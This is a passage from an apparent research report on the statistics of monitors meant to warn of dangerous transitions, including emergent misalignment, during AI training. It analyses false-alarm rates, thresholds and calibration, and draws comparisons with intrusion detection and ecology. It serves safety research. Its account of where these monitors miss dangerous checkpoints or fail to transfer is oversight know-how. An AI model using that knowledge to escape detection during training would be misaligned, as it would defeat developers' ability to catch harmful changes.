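CUSUM is most useful for small, lasting shifts. A three-sigma rule that responds only to increases gives a false alarm about once in 741 readings, and takes 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM takes about 13 when its threshold guarantees an average of at least 741 readings before a false alarm. But if a transition moves the signal by four standard deviations at once, the three-sigma rule will usually detect it at the first reading. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given false-alarm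 rate, judging each reading separately gives the best chance of detecting a change as soon as it happens.

For training monitors, the delay depends on how often developers save checkpoints. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, 18 readings take 18,000 steps, and the transition may be long over by then. Basic CUSUM also assumes that readings are independent and have a stable distribution before the change. If the LLC normally rises during training, CUSUM will add up that rise too, unless the developer first subtracts the expected trend.

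### CUSUM also detects benign transitions

The guarantee on CUSUM's average run length assumes that the distribution of readings never changes. It therefore covers only false alarms caused by noise, not those caused by benign transitions, which change the distribution.

Suppose a benign transition permanently raises the signal by one standard deviation, the shift the monitor is looking for. W then rises by an average of ½ per reading and crosses a threshold of 9.2 after about 18 readings. With a threshold of 20, false alarms from noise would be at least 485 million readings apart on average, but the benign transition would still set off the alarm after about 40 readings. A higher threshold prevents this kind of false alarm only if the signal returns to normal before W reaches it.

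Engineers have the same difficulty with machines. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) gives the example of a sensor that measures a motor's vibration to detect a failing bearing. The vibration also changes when the motor goes from idle to active, which Lau and Tay call a *nuisance change*. The traditional framework for change detection can't distinguish a nuisance change from a fault.

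The solution compares two kinds of explanation for the recent readings, one in which the bearing has failed and one in which it is healthy but the motor may have changed speed at some unknown moment. The alarm goes off only if failure explains the readings much better than the best harmless explanation does. In simulations, this worked better than first detecting any change and then classifying it, because detection mistakes carried over into the classification.

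The method requires a description of the readings in four states: healthy and idle, healthy and active, faulty and idle, and faulty and active. Engineers can get this description by running good and damaged bearings. AI developers have no comparable description of how a warning signal behaves after a dangerous transition, and they would have to allow for many kinds of benign transition, not just one. If a benign and a dangerous transition produce the same distribution of readings, no threshold can separate them.

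### The rule for marking LLC plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues also used a threshold to divide training into stages. They fitted a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates using a Gaussian process, then calculated the curve's slope with respect to log t, where t is the training step. They marked a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero. Because the slope on some plateaus gets close to zero without reaching it, they also marked a boundary wherever the size of the slope was below a small tolerance and at a local minimum. Without the local-minimum requirement, one plateau could produce several neighbouring boundaries.

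Four choices can affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of t or log t, and the tolerance. Wide spacing or heavy smoothing can hide a short plateau, while too little smoothing can make noise look like a plateau.

The choice between t and log t matters because

dλ/d(log t) = t × dλ/dt.

The slope per step and the slope per unit of log t are zero at the same places, but a fixed tolerance has a different effect on each. A tolerance of 5 per unit of log t allows a slope of up to 0.005 per step at step 1,000, but only 0.00005 per step at step 100,000. Using log t can also amplify noise late in training. With checkpoints every 100 steps, neighbouring checkpoints are about 48 times closer in log t at step 50,000 than at step 1,000, so before smoothing, the same error in the LLC causes an error about 48 times larger in the estimated slope.

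Hoogland and colleagues found the end of training harder to divide into stages. They trained their two-layer language model with five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared every time. In three runs, the rule also split the final stage. They drew no conclusions from these possible subdivisions because LLC estimates are very noisy late in training.

Once researchers have fixed the four choices, the rule needs no further human judgement. But it has no guarantee like CUSUM's e^b, so a developer would have to estimate how often noise alone produces a boundary. One way is to simulate smooth LLC curves without plateaus, add errors of a realistic size, apply the rule and count the boundaries it marks.

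Even with perfect LLC estimates, harmless transitions could still set off alarms. Over five stages, the language model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common sequences, and then induction. If all of this was harmless, a safety alarm at every boundary between stages would have produced four false alarms.

### Could the plateau rule run during training?

Hoogland and colleagues applied the rule to finished runs, where the smoothed curve at each checkpoint can use readings from before and after it. During a live run, the later readings don't exist yet, so the curve will be less certain near the latest checkpoint, and new readings may shift or remove a boundary.

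The rule also makes some delay unavoidable. A developer can confirm that the slope has reached a local minimum only after it becomes steeper again, so they can recognise a plateau between two rises in LLC only once the second rise has begun.

A simpler form of smoothing shows how much delay to expect. Suppose a developer estimates the slope by fitting a straight line to the last 21 readings. If the curve bends, the line's slope best matches the curve's slope at the middle of the window, ten checkpoints ago. Using only the last five readings reduces the lag to two checkpoints, but makes the slope estimate almost nine times as noisy if the errors are independent. Smoothing a finished run avoids the lag because the window can include equally many readings before and after each checkpoint.

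The rule could therefore run during training if its smoothing used only past readings and all four choices were fixed in advance. A developer could test this version by replaying old runs one checkpoint at a time, hiding the later readings, and recording when each boundary first appears and whether it later disappears. The boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues published don't show how the rule would perform in this test.

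### Calibrating the threshold on earlier runs

Developers can also set the threshold using several earlier runs that they judge to have been harmless. They record the signal throughout each run and place the threshold above the highest reading from any of them. This method accounts for noise, repeated readings and correlated errors. Unlike CUSUM's guarantee, it also covers benign transitions, provided the new run has the same kinds as the earlier runs.

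The number of reference runs limits how rare false alarms can be. If the threshold is the highest reading from n earlier runs, and the new run is harmless and otherwise comparable to them, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest reading, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 5% per run requires 19 reference runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99. With only four, the rate would be 20%.

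The calculation no longer applies if the new run differs from the earlier ones. A larger model may have noisier readings, and a new data mixture may lead to benign transitions that never occurred before. If a developer sets a three-sigma threshold based on earlier runs and the noise in the new run is 1.5 times as large, the threshold is only two standard deviations from the expected value. The expected number of false crossings over 200 checkpoints then rises from 0.54 to 9.1.

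Thresholds can fail even when the model and task stay the same. When Wang and colleagues applied their rule of ten times the baseline to runs with a different set of random seeds, it produced almost no alarms. None were false, but the rule detected none of the runs that grokked. Another signal, the overall size of the weights, had a similar problem, even though it separated grokking runs from other runs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). They chose its threshold to give a 50% false-positive rate on one set of seeds, but it produced no alarms on the other set.

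Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and then tested it under new conditions. On new datasets, it missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. On runs that updated all the weights, it missed about 22%, although the false-positive rate stayed below 3%. The AUROC was still above 0.9, so the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but its threshold was wrong for these runs.

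Results on larger models were mixed. Monitors calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion weights transferred well to Phi-4, which has 14 billion. On a Qwen model of the same size, the monitor version that had performed best on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on runs of the Qwen model reduced the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed to 16.4%. When a model was misaligned before fine-tuning began, the original monitor failed, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

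A developer can use harmless reference runs to estimate how many false alarms to expect, but estimating how many dangers the monitor will miss requires calibration data that includes dangerous examples. When Nghiem and colleagues left out the datasets that most consistently caused misalignment, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

The threshold should also be chosen before looking at the test runs. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers switched an image model to very small batches partway through training. Within 25 batches, their signal differed from that of an unchanged run, while the difference in loss was still within the noise. But they had picked the threshold afterwards and had only one run for each condition. They say the result should not be quoted as a detection time without first running a ROC analysis on several seeds. The early shift also preceded an improvement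 in the model's accuracy.

Developers can prepare a monitor for some changes in training. Nghiem and colleagues adapted theirs to longer training by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the monitor information about the training step. One version then caught every dangerous checkpoint in the longer runs and raised few false alarms in most of the harmless ones. But a developer training a model larger than any before it has no reference run of that size to add to the calibration data.

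## What false-alarm rates have been measured for signals taken during training?

Researchers have counted false alarms in only a few small experiments, with results ranging from 0 in 33 harmless runs to 10 in 10. None of these experiments covers the full training of a large language model. Most studies of warning signals don't count false alarms, because they examine only training runs in which a transition occurred.

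### Ten stages in two small models

Hoogland and colleagues applied their plateau rule for the LLC to two small transformers, the language model with about three million weights and a model with about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression. The second model received pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear relationship, plus some noise, and predicted the next output. The plateau rule divided each run into five stages.

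| Stage | Training steps | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions based on common pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common longer sequences, and use of a token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | No significant change |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | A best guess that ignores the example pairs |
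| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learning from the example pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline, continued |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | No significant change |

Eight of the ten stages coincided with a change in structure or behaviour, but that isn't an 80% success rate, because the researchers marked the boundaries first and then searched many different measures for changes that matched them. A network changes in so many ways that such a search might find something in almost any long stretch of training. One way to check would be to place boundaries at random, run the same search without knowing which boundaries were real, and compare the results.

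Recurrence across runs is stronger evidence that the stages are real. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs of the language model, and LR1 to LR5 in all five runs of the regression model, each with a different random seed. Even if noise had a 50% chance of producing a particular boundary in each run, the chance of finding it in all five would be only about 3%. Such noise could easily explain why LM5 split in only three of the five runs. Recurrence can't rule out an error that affects every run in the same way, such as unsuitable sampler settings.

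Whether LM5 and LR5 count as false alarms depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. If it is meant to warn of danger, every boundary in such small models is presumably a false alarm. If it is meant to detect structural change, they are false alarms only if no such change occurred, which is much harder to show.

The boundary at the start of LM5 also marks the end of LM4, when the induction heads had finished forming, so an alarm there would have responded to a real event even if nothing happened afterwards. The researchers may also have missed a change within LM5. They measured things such as pairs of tokens, longer sequences and induction, which might not have shown whether the model had learned to close brackets, for example. They say their list of changes isn't exhaustive.

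Researchers can't attribute the boundary of an unexplained stage to noise unless they repeat the LLC estimates with fresh random numbers and find that the boundary disappears. They also can't attribute it to a benign transition without identifying what changed and why it was harmless.

The study also provides no way to calculate a false-positive rate, because the rule assigns every moment of training to some stage and the researchers didn't identify in advance any periods when nothing should happen.

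### Tests on known transitions

Hennick and Corlouer tested their warning signal on transitions that other researchers had already described. The signal comes from the covariance matrix of the losses on a probe set, which they call a *2-datapoint reduced density matrix*, a name borrowed from quantum physics. Its entry for inputs i and j is

C_ij = average of (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ − ℓ̄ⱼ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i and ℓ̄ᵢ its average. The averages run over a collection of similar weights. These can be a narrow random cloud around one checkpoint, which is useful in the first few steps of training, or the weights that training itself passed through in a recent window.

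The *spectral heat capacity* is the variance of this matrix's eigenvalues, each of which measures the strength of one shared pattern. For example, if the losses on four inputs fluctuate independently and equally, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the heat capacity is 0. If the losses start to move together, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the heat capacity rises to 2.43. A related measure, the *participation ratio*, estimates how many patterns matter. It is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, and it falls from 4 to about 1.2 in this example.

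Hennick and Corlouer tested the heat capacity in four settings: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment. It gave early warning in all four without any tuning. They say that essentially all of these were known transitions that they could reproduce. They knew when each transition happened and checked when the heat capacity spiked relative to that time.

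This design measures sensitivity, but it can't measure the false-alarm rate because the tests didn't include a set of harmless cases. Howe points out that the study reports no false-alarm rate.

A signal can do well in such tests by going off often. If any alarm in the 1,000 steps before a transition counts as a warning, an alarm that goes off at random, once every 500 steps on average, would have an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of "predicting" a given transition. It would have a 56% chance of predicting all four transitions in a study. To tell this alarm from a good one, researchers would have to count how often it went off at other times.

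Three of the four settings were also harmless. If a safety monitor had gone off in all four, only the warning of emergent misalignment would have been a true alarm. Developers couldn't infer a monitor's precision in ordinary training from that one-in-four figure, though, because the researchers chose the mix of transitions. Early-warning research in ecology and climate science has had a similar selection problem.

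*Spectral Edge Dynamics* has more runs but the same limitation. The gap between singular values changed before grokking in all 24 runs that used *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The miss rate in such runs is therefore probably below about 12%. But these runs don't show how often the gap would change in a run that was never going to grok.

### Runs in which the transition never comes

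To count false alarms, researchers need runs in which the predicted event doesn't happen. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) produced such runs in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* by changing only which examples a model trains on.

Their models learned addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to 0 at 97. Half of the 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers went into the training set. With a random split, the model grokked. The researchers then kept each pair (a, b) on the same side of the split as its mirror image (b, a), which has the same sum. The training set was still half of the data, but it contained less information because it included only half of the mirrored pairs. A random split includes at least one version of about three quarters of them. With the same model and training settings, accuracy on unseen sums stayed low in all ten repetitions.

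Two proposed indicators of grokking still appeared. One is the *slingshot*, a series of sudden spikes in the training loss after the model has fitted its training examples. Earlier work had found that grokking almost always came near the start of slingshots, but the spikes also occurred in the new setup. The other indicator is the strength of a few wave frequencies in the network, which the known circuit for modular addition uses to compute sums. Some frequencies stood out here too, though much less than in models that grokked, so a high enough threshold might avoid the false alarm. Tian and colleagues didn't set thresholds or count alarms, so their examples show that false alarms occur but not how often.

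*Feature Lottery?* reports how often grokking followed its signal, which is based on fitting a set of clusters to a network's internal activity. The signal occurs when the variance of the activity along its widest direction exceeds the variance within each cluster, at which point the clusters can begin to separate. In all 15 runs on modular addition, this happened within the first 34 to 60 steps. Twelve runs later grokked, but the other three, which had no weight decay, didn't grok within 50,000 steps.

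The crossing occurred in all 12 runs that grokked (its sensitivity) and in all three that did not (its false-positive rate). It therefore carried no information about which runs would grok, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. The paper treats the crossing as a sign that a model has become able to grok, and uses the strength of the weight decay to predict when it will.

Even these three false alarms are uncertain, because the runs, which had no weight decay, may have ended too soon. In the same experiments, models with weak weight decay took an average of about 88,000 or 147,000 steps to grok, so most of those runs would also have looked like failures if they had been cut off at 50,000 steps. The signal in the three runs may have been early rather than wrong, although the paper's theory predicts that they would never grok.

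### Runs that block a capability on purpose

Howe avoided this uncertainty by making the capability impossible or giving the model no reason to learn it. Some models had only one layer, which can't form the usual induction circuit, and others trained on text without any repetition. Across two kinds of artificial language, the combined alarm, which requires both the previous-token head and early copying behaviour, did not go off in any of 33 such runs.

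Howe fixed the rules before producing the test runs, and published both the rules that worked and those that failed. Several failures came from an earlier set of 466 grokking runs. One signal used a spectrum like Hennick and Corlouer's and needed no labelled data. It seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice in validation, but in the confirmation test it raised false alarms on new runs in which the capability was blocked. Closer inspection showed that it had mostly been detecting the experimental changes to training, not the approach of grokking.

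In another group of runs, no alarm rule could keep the false-alarm rate to 5%. The blocked models had formed the internal structure needed for the task but still couldn't perform it, and their signals showed more apparent progress than those of successful models had shown before succeeding. This is a serious problem for alarms based on structure, since partly built or unused mechanisms may be common in large networks.

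Reducing a monitor's false alarms can also make it less reliable when the training method changes. Howe built a rule from several measurements, including the overall size of the weights, that gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice while keeping false alarms within the 5% limit. The extra measurements reduced false alarms by tying the rule to the conditions that usually accompany grokking. When Howe changed the training method so that the size of the weights no longer changed in the usual way, the rule stopped giving useful warnings. A simpler probe still worked but was more prone to false alarms. Developers should therefore measure sensitivity again whenever they change the training method, even if the monitor raises no alarms.

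### A warning that preceded an improvement

Some signals detect that training has departed from its normal course but don't show whether the change is good or bad. *Feature Lottery?* describes a clear example in models that learned to recognise image features without labels.

The experiment compared one healthy run of 50 epochs with several altered runs. In one, the researchers removed a step called sharpening, which helps prevent the model from giving similar outputs for every image. In another, they cut the batch size from 256 images to 32. In both cases the signal differed noticeably from the healthy run's by epoch 2, while the models' accuracy at grouping images diverged only by epoch 10. By epoch 50, accuracy was about 55% in the healthy run, 25% in the run without sharpening, and 70% in the run with smaller batches.

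An alarm based on the size of the difference would have gone off in both altered runs, and a developer who stopped training in response would have lost the better model in one of them. The full path of the signal might distinguish the two outcomes, but the experiment had only one run of each kind. With only one healthy run, there is also no way to tell how often two healthy runs would differ by as much.

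### Predicting failed training runs

Error rates are easier to measure when everyone can agree on what failure means. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers, using three network designs on two datasets. They counted a run as failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy was below a limit, which a computer can check without human judgement. They set the limits before generating any data, at 30% to 80% depending on the network and dataset.

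The researchers recorded the loss, the training accuracy, how consistent the gradients' direction was, how fast the weights grew, and how many units in the last hidden layer were inactive. They set aside a fifth of the configurations for the final test. Their predictor used data from the first five of 15 epochs, together with settings such as the learning rate. It predicted whether a run would finish in the better half of its group with an AUROC of 0.983 to 0.998.

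These figures are for ranking runs, which Naik and colleagues treat as a separate task from predicting failures, and an AUROC isn't a false-positive rate. If the scores of the better and worse halves of the runs follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that caught 90% of the worse half would go off in roughly 4% of the better half at an AUROC of 0.983, and roughly 0.3% at 0.998. The real rates could be quite different if the curves have other shapes.

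Naik and colleagues chose many settings near the boundary between success and failure, because obvious cases would have made prediction too easy. An ordinary developer's runs would contain a different share of hard cases, so the error rates would change. The researchers recommend using the predictions to help people allocate computing power, rather than to stop runs automatically.

No measurement reveals a dangerous structure as plainly as a diverging loss reveals a failed training run. A model can acquire a harmful skill while its accuracy remains excellent, so a monitor that predicts poor accuracy would not be expected to go off. To label training runs as dangerous or harmless, researchers would need tests for the relevant skills and tendencies, and any mistakes in those tests would carry over into the measured false-alarm rate.

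### What small counts can prove

When a monitor raises no false alarms in a test, its true false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is f and the harmless cases are independent, the probability of no alarms in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*: if there are no alarms in n harmless cases, researchers can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below about 3/n. For Howe's 33 blocked runs, the limit is about 9%.

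The next table gives the results of this and similar calculations for the false-alarm counts available so far. It includes two monitors from earlier sections: Wang and colleagues' grokking alarm, set at ten times the baseline error, and Nghiem and colleagues' emergent misalignment monitor.

| Signal | Harmless cases | False alarms | Plausible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe, combined alarm | 33 runs | 0 | Below 9% |
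| Howe, previous-token head alone, second language | 10 runs | 10 | Above 74% |
| *Feature Lottery?*, crossing as a forecast of grokking | 3 runs | 3 | Above 37% |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 runs | 6 | 21% to 79% |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 251 checkpoints | 5 | 0.65% to 4.6% |

In the first four rows, "harmless" means only that the predicted event, induction or grokking, didn't happen. Only Nghiem and colleagues tested for something that developers would want to prevent. Their estimate is also the most precise, but it applies only to fine-tuning. The range in the table assumes their checkpoints are independent, whereas they calculated their own range of 0.4% to 4.4% by resampling whole runs.

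All of these limits are far above the false-positive rate developers would need if danger is rare. In the earlier example, where one transition in 10,000 was dangerous, that rate had to be about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Even the lower end of the table's range for Nghiem and colleagues is about 65 times as high.

### What a convincing measurement would need

By the rule of three, showing that a false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no alarms. With one alarm, it would take about 47,000.

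A monitor would have to be much better than the target to pass this test reliably. With a true false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an alarm. For a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

Independent cases are also hard to obtain. Checkpoints from the same run share a dataset, a random seed and most of their history, so 1,000 checkpoints provide less evidence than 1,000 separate runs. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 cases per run and a correlation of 0.01, each run provides as much evidence as about 91 independent cases, and researchers would need about 330 runs. With a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 3,000.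 If each run counted as one case, even the 23,788 small classifiers that Naik and colleagues trained would be too few, and many of those runs failed.

Researchers would need long runs, since short ones leave out the benign transitions and changes in noise that come late in training. They would also have to fix the threshold, the probe set and the rules for combining neighbouring alarms before starting.

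After that, every alarm should count, even those that seem easy to explain. Suppose a monitor raises eight alarms in 10,000 harmless cases, and the researchers discard six because they came just after a loss spike. The reported rate falls from 0.08% to 0.02%, but a developer using the monitor would still have to deal with all eight. Leaving out alarms after loss spikes is reasonable only if the monitor also suppresses such alarms in real use, and if researchers count any dangers it misses as a result.

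The kinds of harmless cases may matter more than their number. Howe's previous-token alarm had a false-positive rate of 0 out of 10 in one language and 10 out of 10 in the other. A test that drew 90% of its cases from the first language and 10% from the second would give a rate of about 10%, which matches neither language's rate. Thirty thousand quiet stretches of training would show how often noise causes alarms, but not how often benign transitions do. Researchers should therefore report separate rates for periods with no known change, ordinary benign transitions, and harmless changes chosen because they resemble dangerous ones.

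Howe suggests that AI companies build a library of training runs in which they block a capability, for example by removing the training data it depends on. A company typically trains its largest model once and has no comparable run without the capability. A library of smaller models would be more practical, although its false-alarm rates might not apply to the largest ones. Each run would also be a valid harmless case only for the blocked capability. For instance, a model trained without text about computer security could still learn to deceive its users, and an alarm during that run might be correct.

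## What did security, ecology and climate research learn from warnings based on anomalies?

Warning signals for AI training have almost no track record, but researchers in computer security, ecology and climate science have worked for decades on alarms triggered by unusual behaviour. Their detectors often did well on simulated or hand-picked cases but raised mostly false alarms on real data. Only some of the causes also exist in AI training, because developers can repeat a training run and inspect the network at every step, which nobody can do with a lake or an ocean.

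### Why anomaly detectors rarely left the laboratory

A *misuse detector* searches computer traffic for known signs of an attack, such as a string of characters that a certain piece of malware sends. An *anomaly detector* learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alert when traffic deviates from that, so in principle it can catch attacks nobody has seen before.

By 2010, researchers had been publishing anomaly detectors with good test results for about two decades, but organisations used misuse detectors almost exclusively. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why by comparing intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as product recommendation.

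Errors in intrusion detection can do more harm than errors in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but an analyst may spend hours on a false alert, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Another difference is that normal network traffic varies widely in data volume, connection length and mix of programs, so unusual events happen constantly without any attacker. Averages over hours or days are steadier, but they can hide a brief attack.

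Sommer and Paxson called the third difference a *semantic gap*. The detector finds activity that differs from its training data, but the operator needs to know whether that activity is harmful. The answer often depends on local policy. A large overnight file transfer might be theft at one company and a routine backup at another. A spam filter has an easier task because it learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector typically learns only from normal traffic.

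All three difficulties apply to AI training, and the second may be worse there. Network traffic has a typical range, but a model is supposed to change throughout training, so a detector has no fixed normal state to learn. However, a developer has every weight and can run experiments on the model, whereas a network operator sees only the traffic.

### What security alerts turn out to be

Misuse detectors have a semantic gap too. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115.6 million alerts that a rule-based monitor raised between 2018 and 2022 at the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, where 0.01% of alerts corresponded to true attacks. They sorted the alerts from the final 20 months of that period by cause.

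| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

*Benign triggers* are correct but harmless alerts, similar to the alarms that benign transitions set off. About 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the centre's defences with its agreement, and another 2.6 million recorded logging failures. Explaining the alerts took extensive manual work with two of the centre's analysts, and nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained.

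The 0.01% depends heavily on what counts as one alert. A single break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 true alerts, because the intruder used the captured server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Without that attack, only about one alert in 1.1 million would have been true. On the day of the break-in, 6% of the centre's alerts were related to it. On the day someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only one of the 24,921 alerts was relevant.

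The monitor also raised no relevant network alert for four of the 11 known attacks during the four years. In all four, the intruder had taken over a user's account, which made the activity hard to distinguish from the owner's. After one of these intruders mined cryptocurrency, the centre wrote a rule to detect mining, which caught a later case. AI developers could write similar rules for a dangerous transition they had already studied, but not for the first of its kind.

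Yang and colleagues don't expect their figures to hold for every centre, because the one they studied has an unusually open network. A commercial centre had a similar imbalance. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, counted about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents at two of its customers over 390 days, or about one incident for every 700,000 alerts. One incident can raise many alerts, so this ratio doesn't measure precision. The total also includes alerts from rules that the centre had switched off for being too noisy.

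A minority of the rules produced most of the alerts. Rules created significantly more needless work if they relied on an indirect sign of an attack, didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones, or were made broad in the hope of catching more variants. An alarm on the LLC is, by these standards, a very broad rule based on a very indirect sign.

Security alerts can be precise, although the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still calls the base-rate problem a primary cause of alert fatigue. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) report a system that combines many weak alerts into a few strong ones. In a company with more than 50,000 employees, it detected all 592 attacks with two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. But AI developers have no comparable collection of dangerous transitions on which to test a warning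 system.

Security teams can also add a source of alerts to a list of exceptions once they know it is harmless. Developers could similarly list transitions that recur at about the same point in every run, such as the formation of induction heads. The list would be least useful for a model larger than any before it, because unfamiliar transitions are most likely there.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists started from a theory of what should happen before an abrupt change. A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then quickly turn murky with algae. A *tipping point* is the threshold at which a small further push moves a system into a different stable state.

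Picture the lake's condition as a ball in a bowl. As the tipping point approaches, the bowl gets shallower, and the ball takes longer to roll back after each disturbance. This is *critical slowing down*. If x is the distance from the resting state, r the rate of recovery and σ the strength of the random disturbances, then close to the resting state

dx = −r x dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise. Once x has settled into its typical range, its variance is σ²/(2r), and the correlation between readings taken a time Δ apart is e^(−rΔ). If r falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart (the *autocorrelation*) rises from 0.14 to 0.82. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation. They hoped to use these signals in very different ecosystems without a detailed model of each.

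According to the variance formula, stronger disturbances can also cause false alarms, because they raise the variance even if the system is as stable as ever. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, simulated six systems in two ways. In one, the system approached a tipping point and began to flicker between two states. In the other, conditions stayed constant but the noise temporarily increased. In most of the systems, variance distinguished the two cases little better than chance (AUROC near 0.5). A neural network trained on 4,000 simulated histories did much better, but it missed the flickering in two of five real records.

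Developers change the noise in AI training whenever they change the learning rate, so this kind of false alarm can occur there too. But the theory's main premise is that the system rests in a stable state while something slowly weakens that state. This is often untrue of AI training, because during most of it the loss is still falling and the weights haven't settled. For example, the ability described earlier, which depends on two parts, grows according to dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). Near p = 0, this is approximately dp/dt = 2p, so small disturbances grow from the start, at a constant relative rate. With no recovery to slow down, the ability would appear without this kind of warning. The theory may fit better when a network has settled on a plateau and a steady pressure such as weight decay gradually pushes it off.

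Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual warning signals can be absent before a tipping point in fairly simple ecological models. Recovery slows only in the direction in which the system is losing stability, so a measurement that barely changes in that direction shows no warning. In AI training, a probe set that doesn't use a new circuit has the same weakness. Conversely, Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no tipping points.

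### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968, the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction that rested on a calculation. A mathematics instructor had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The jury needed to know the probability that a person who does match is innocent, which can be much higher because a large city may contain several people who match. Confusing the two probabilities is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*.

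*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that testing warning signals on historical collapses invites a similar mistake. Some populations collapse because conditions slowly get worse, which is what the signals are meant to detect. Others collapse through a run of bad luck under constant conditions. Such bad luck is rare, but researchers who search the records for collapses will select the populations that had it.

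To measure the effect, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations with fixed rules for births and deaths. With the settings they give, a population hovered around 500 animals, and deaths outpaced births if it fell below about 250. Nothing ever pushed it towards a tipping point. Even so, 266 populations collapsed by chance. (The paper gives the number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. Its remark that about 1% of simulations collapse fits the larger number.)

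They took 500 readings from before each collapse and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window. To measure whether these were rising, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of values in which the later one is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A steadily rising signal has a τ of 1. Many of the collapsed populations had a significantly higher τ than simulations chosen at random from the same model. A second model gave a similar result. The paper shows the distributions but sets no alarm threshold, so it doesn't provide a false-positive rate.

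The further a population falls below its usual size, the more strongly it tends to recover, so it can reach the threshold by chance only through several losses in quick succession. The signals rose because neighbouring readings during such a fall resemble each other, which raises the autocorrelation, and are far from the average, which raises the variance.

All 266 populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that this doesn't make the alarms correct, because at the moment of the forecast a population in this position was still more likely to recover. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any large excursion can produce the same misleading pattern, whether or not a collapse follows. An alternative method, which fits the equations of an approaching tipping point to the data, found no sign of one in any of the 266 cases, though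 Boettiger and Hastings warn that the bias can affect this method too.

The same selection occurs when AI researchers test a signal only on runs that grokked, or only on transitions they already know about. An ecosystem has a single history, but AI developers can use replication, the remedy that Boettiger and Hastings recommend. They could return to a checkpoint from just before a transition and continue training 20 times, with the data in a different order each time. If the ability appeared in all 20 continuations, the network was probably already heading towards it. If it appeared in only one, chance played a large part, and no signal at that checkpoint could have predicted it reliably. Twenty continuations, each 1% as long as the full run, would take 20% of the run's computing power, which is trivial for a small model but a major expense for the largest ones.

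Whether a transition happened by chance or was bound to happen matters less for safety than for ecological theory, because a dangerous capability is equally dangerous either way. Chance mainly limits how early anyone can predict the capability.

### Tests on real ecosystems

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) studied 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea, averaging 39 years in length. They did not choose the records for showing a collapse. They looked for turning points in the abundance of each group and counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

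| Signal | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed turning points | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 16 | 90 | 64 | 15% | 20% |
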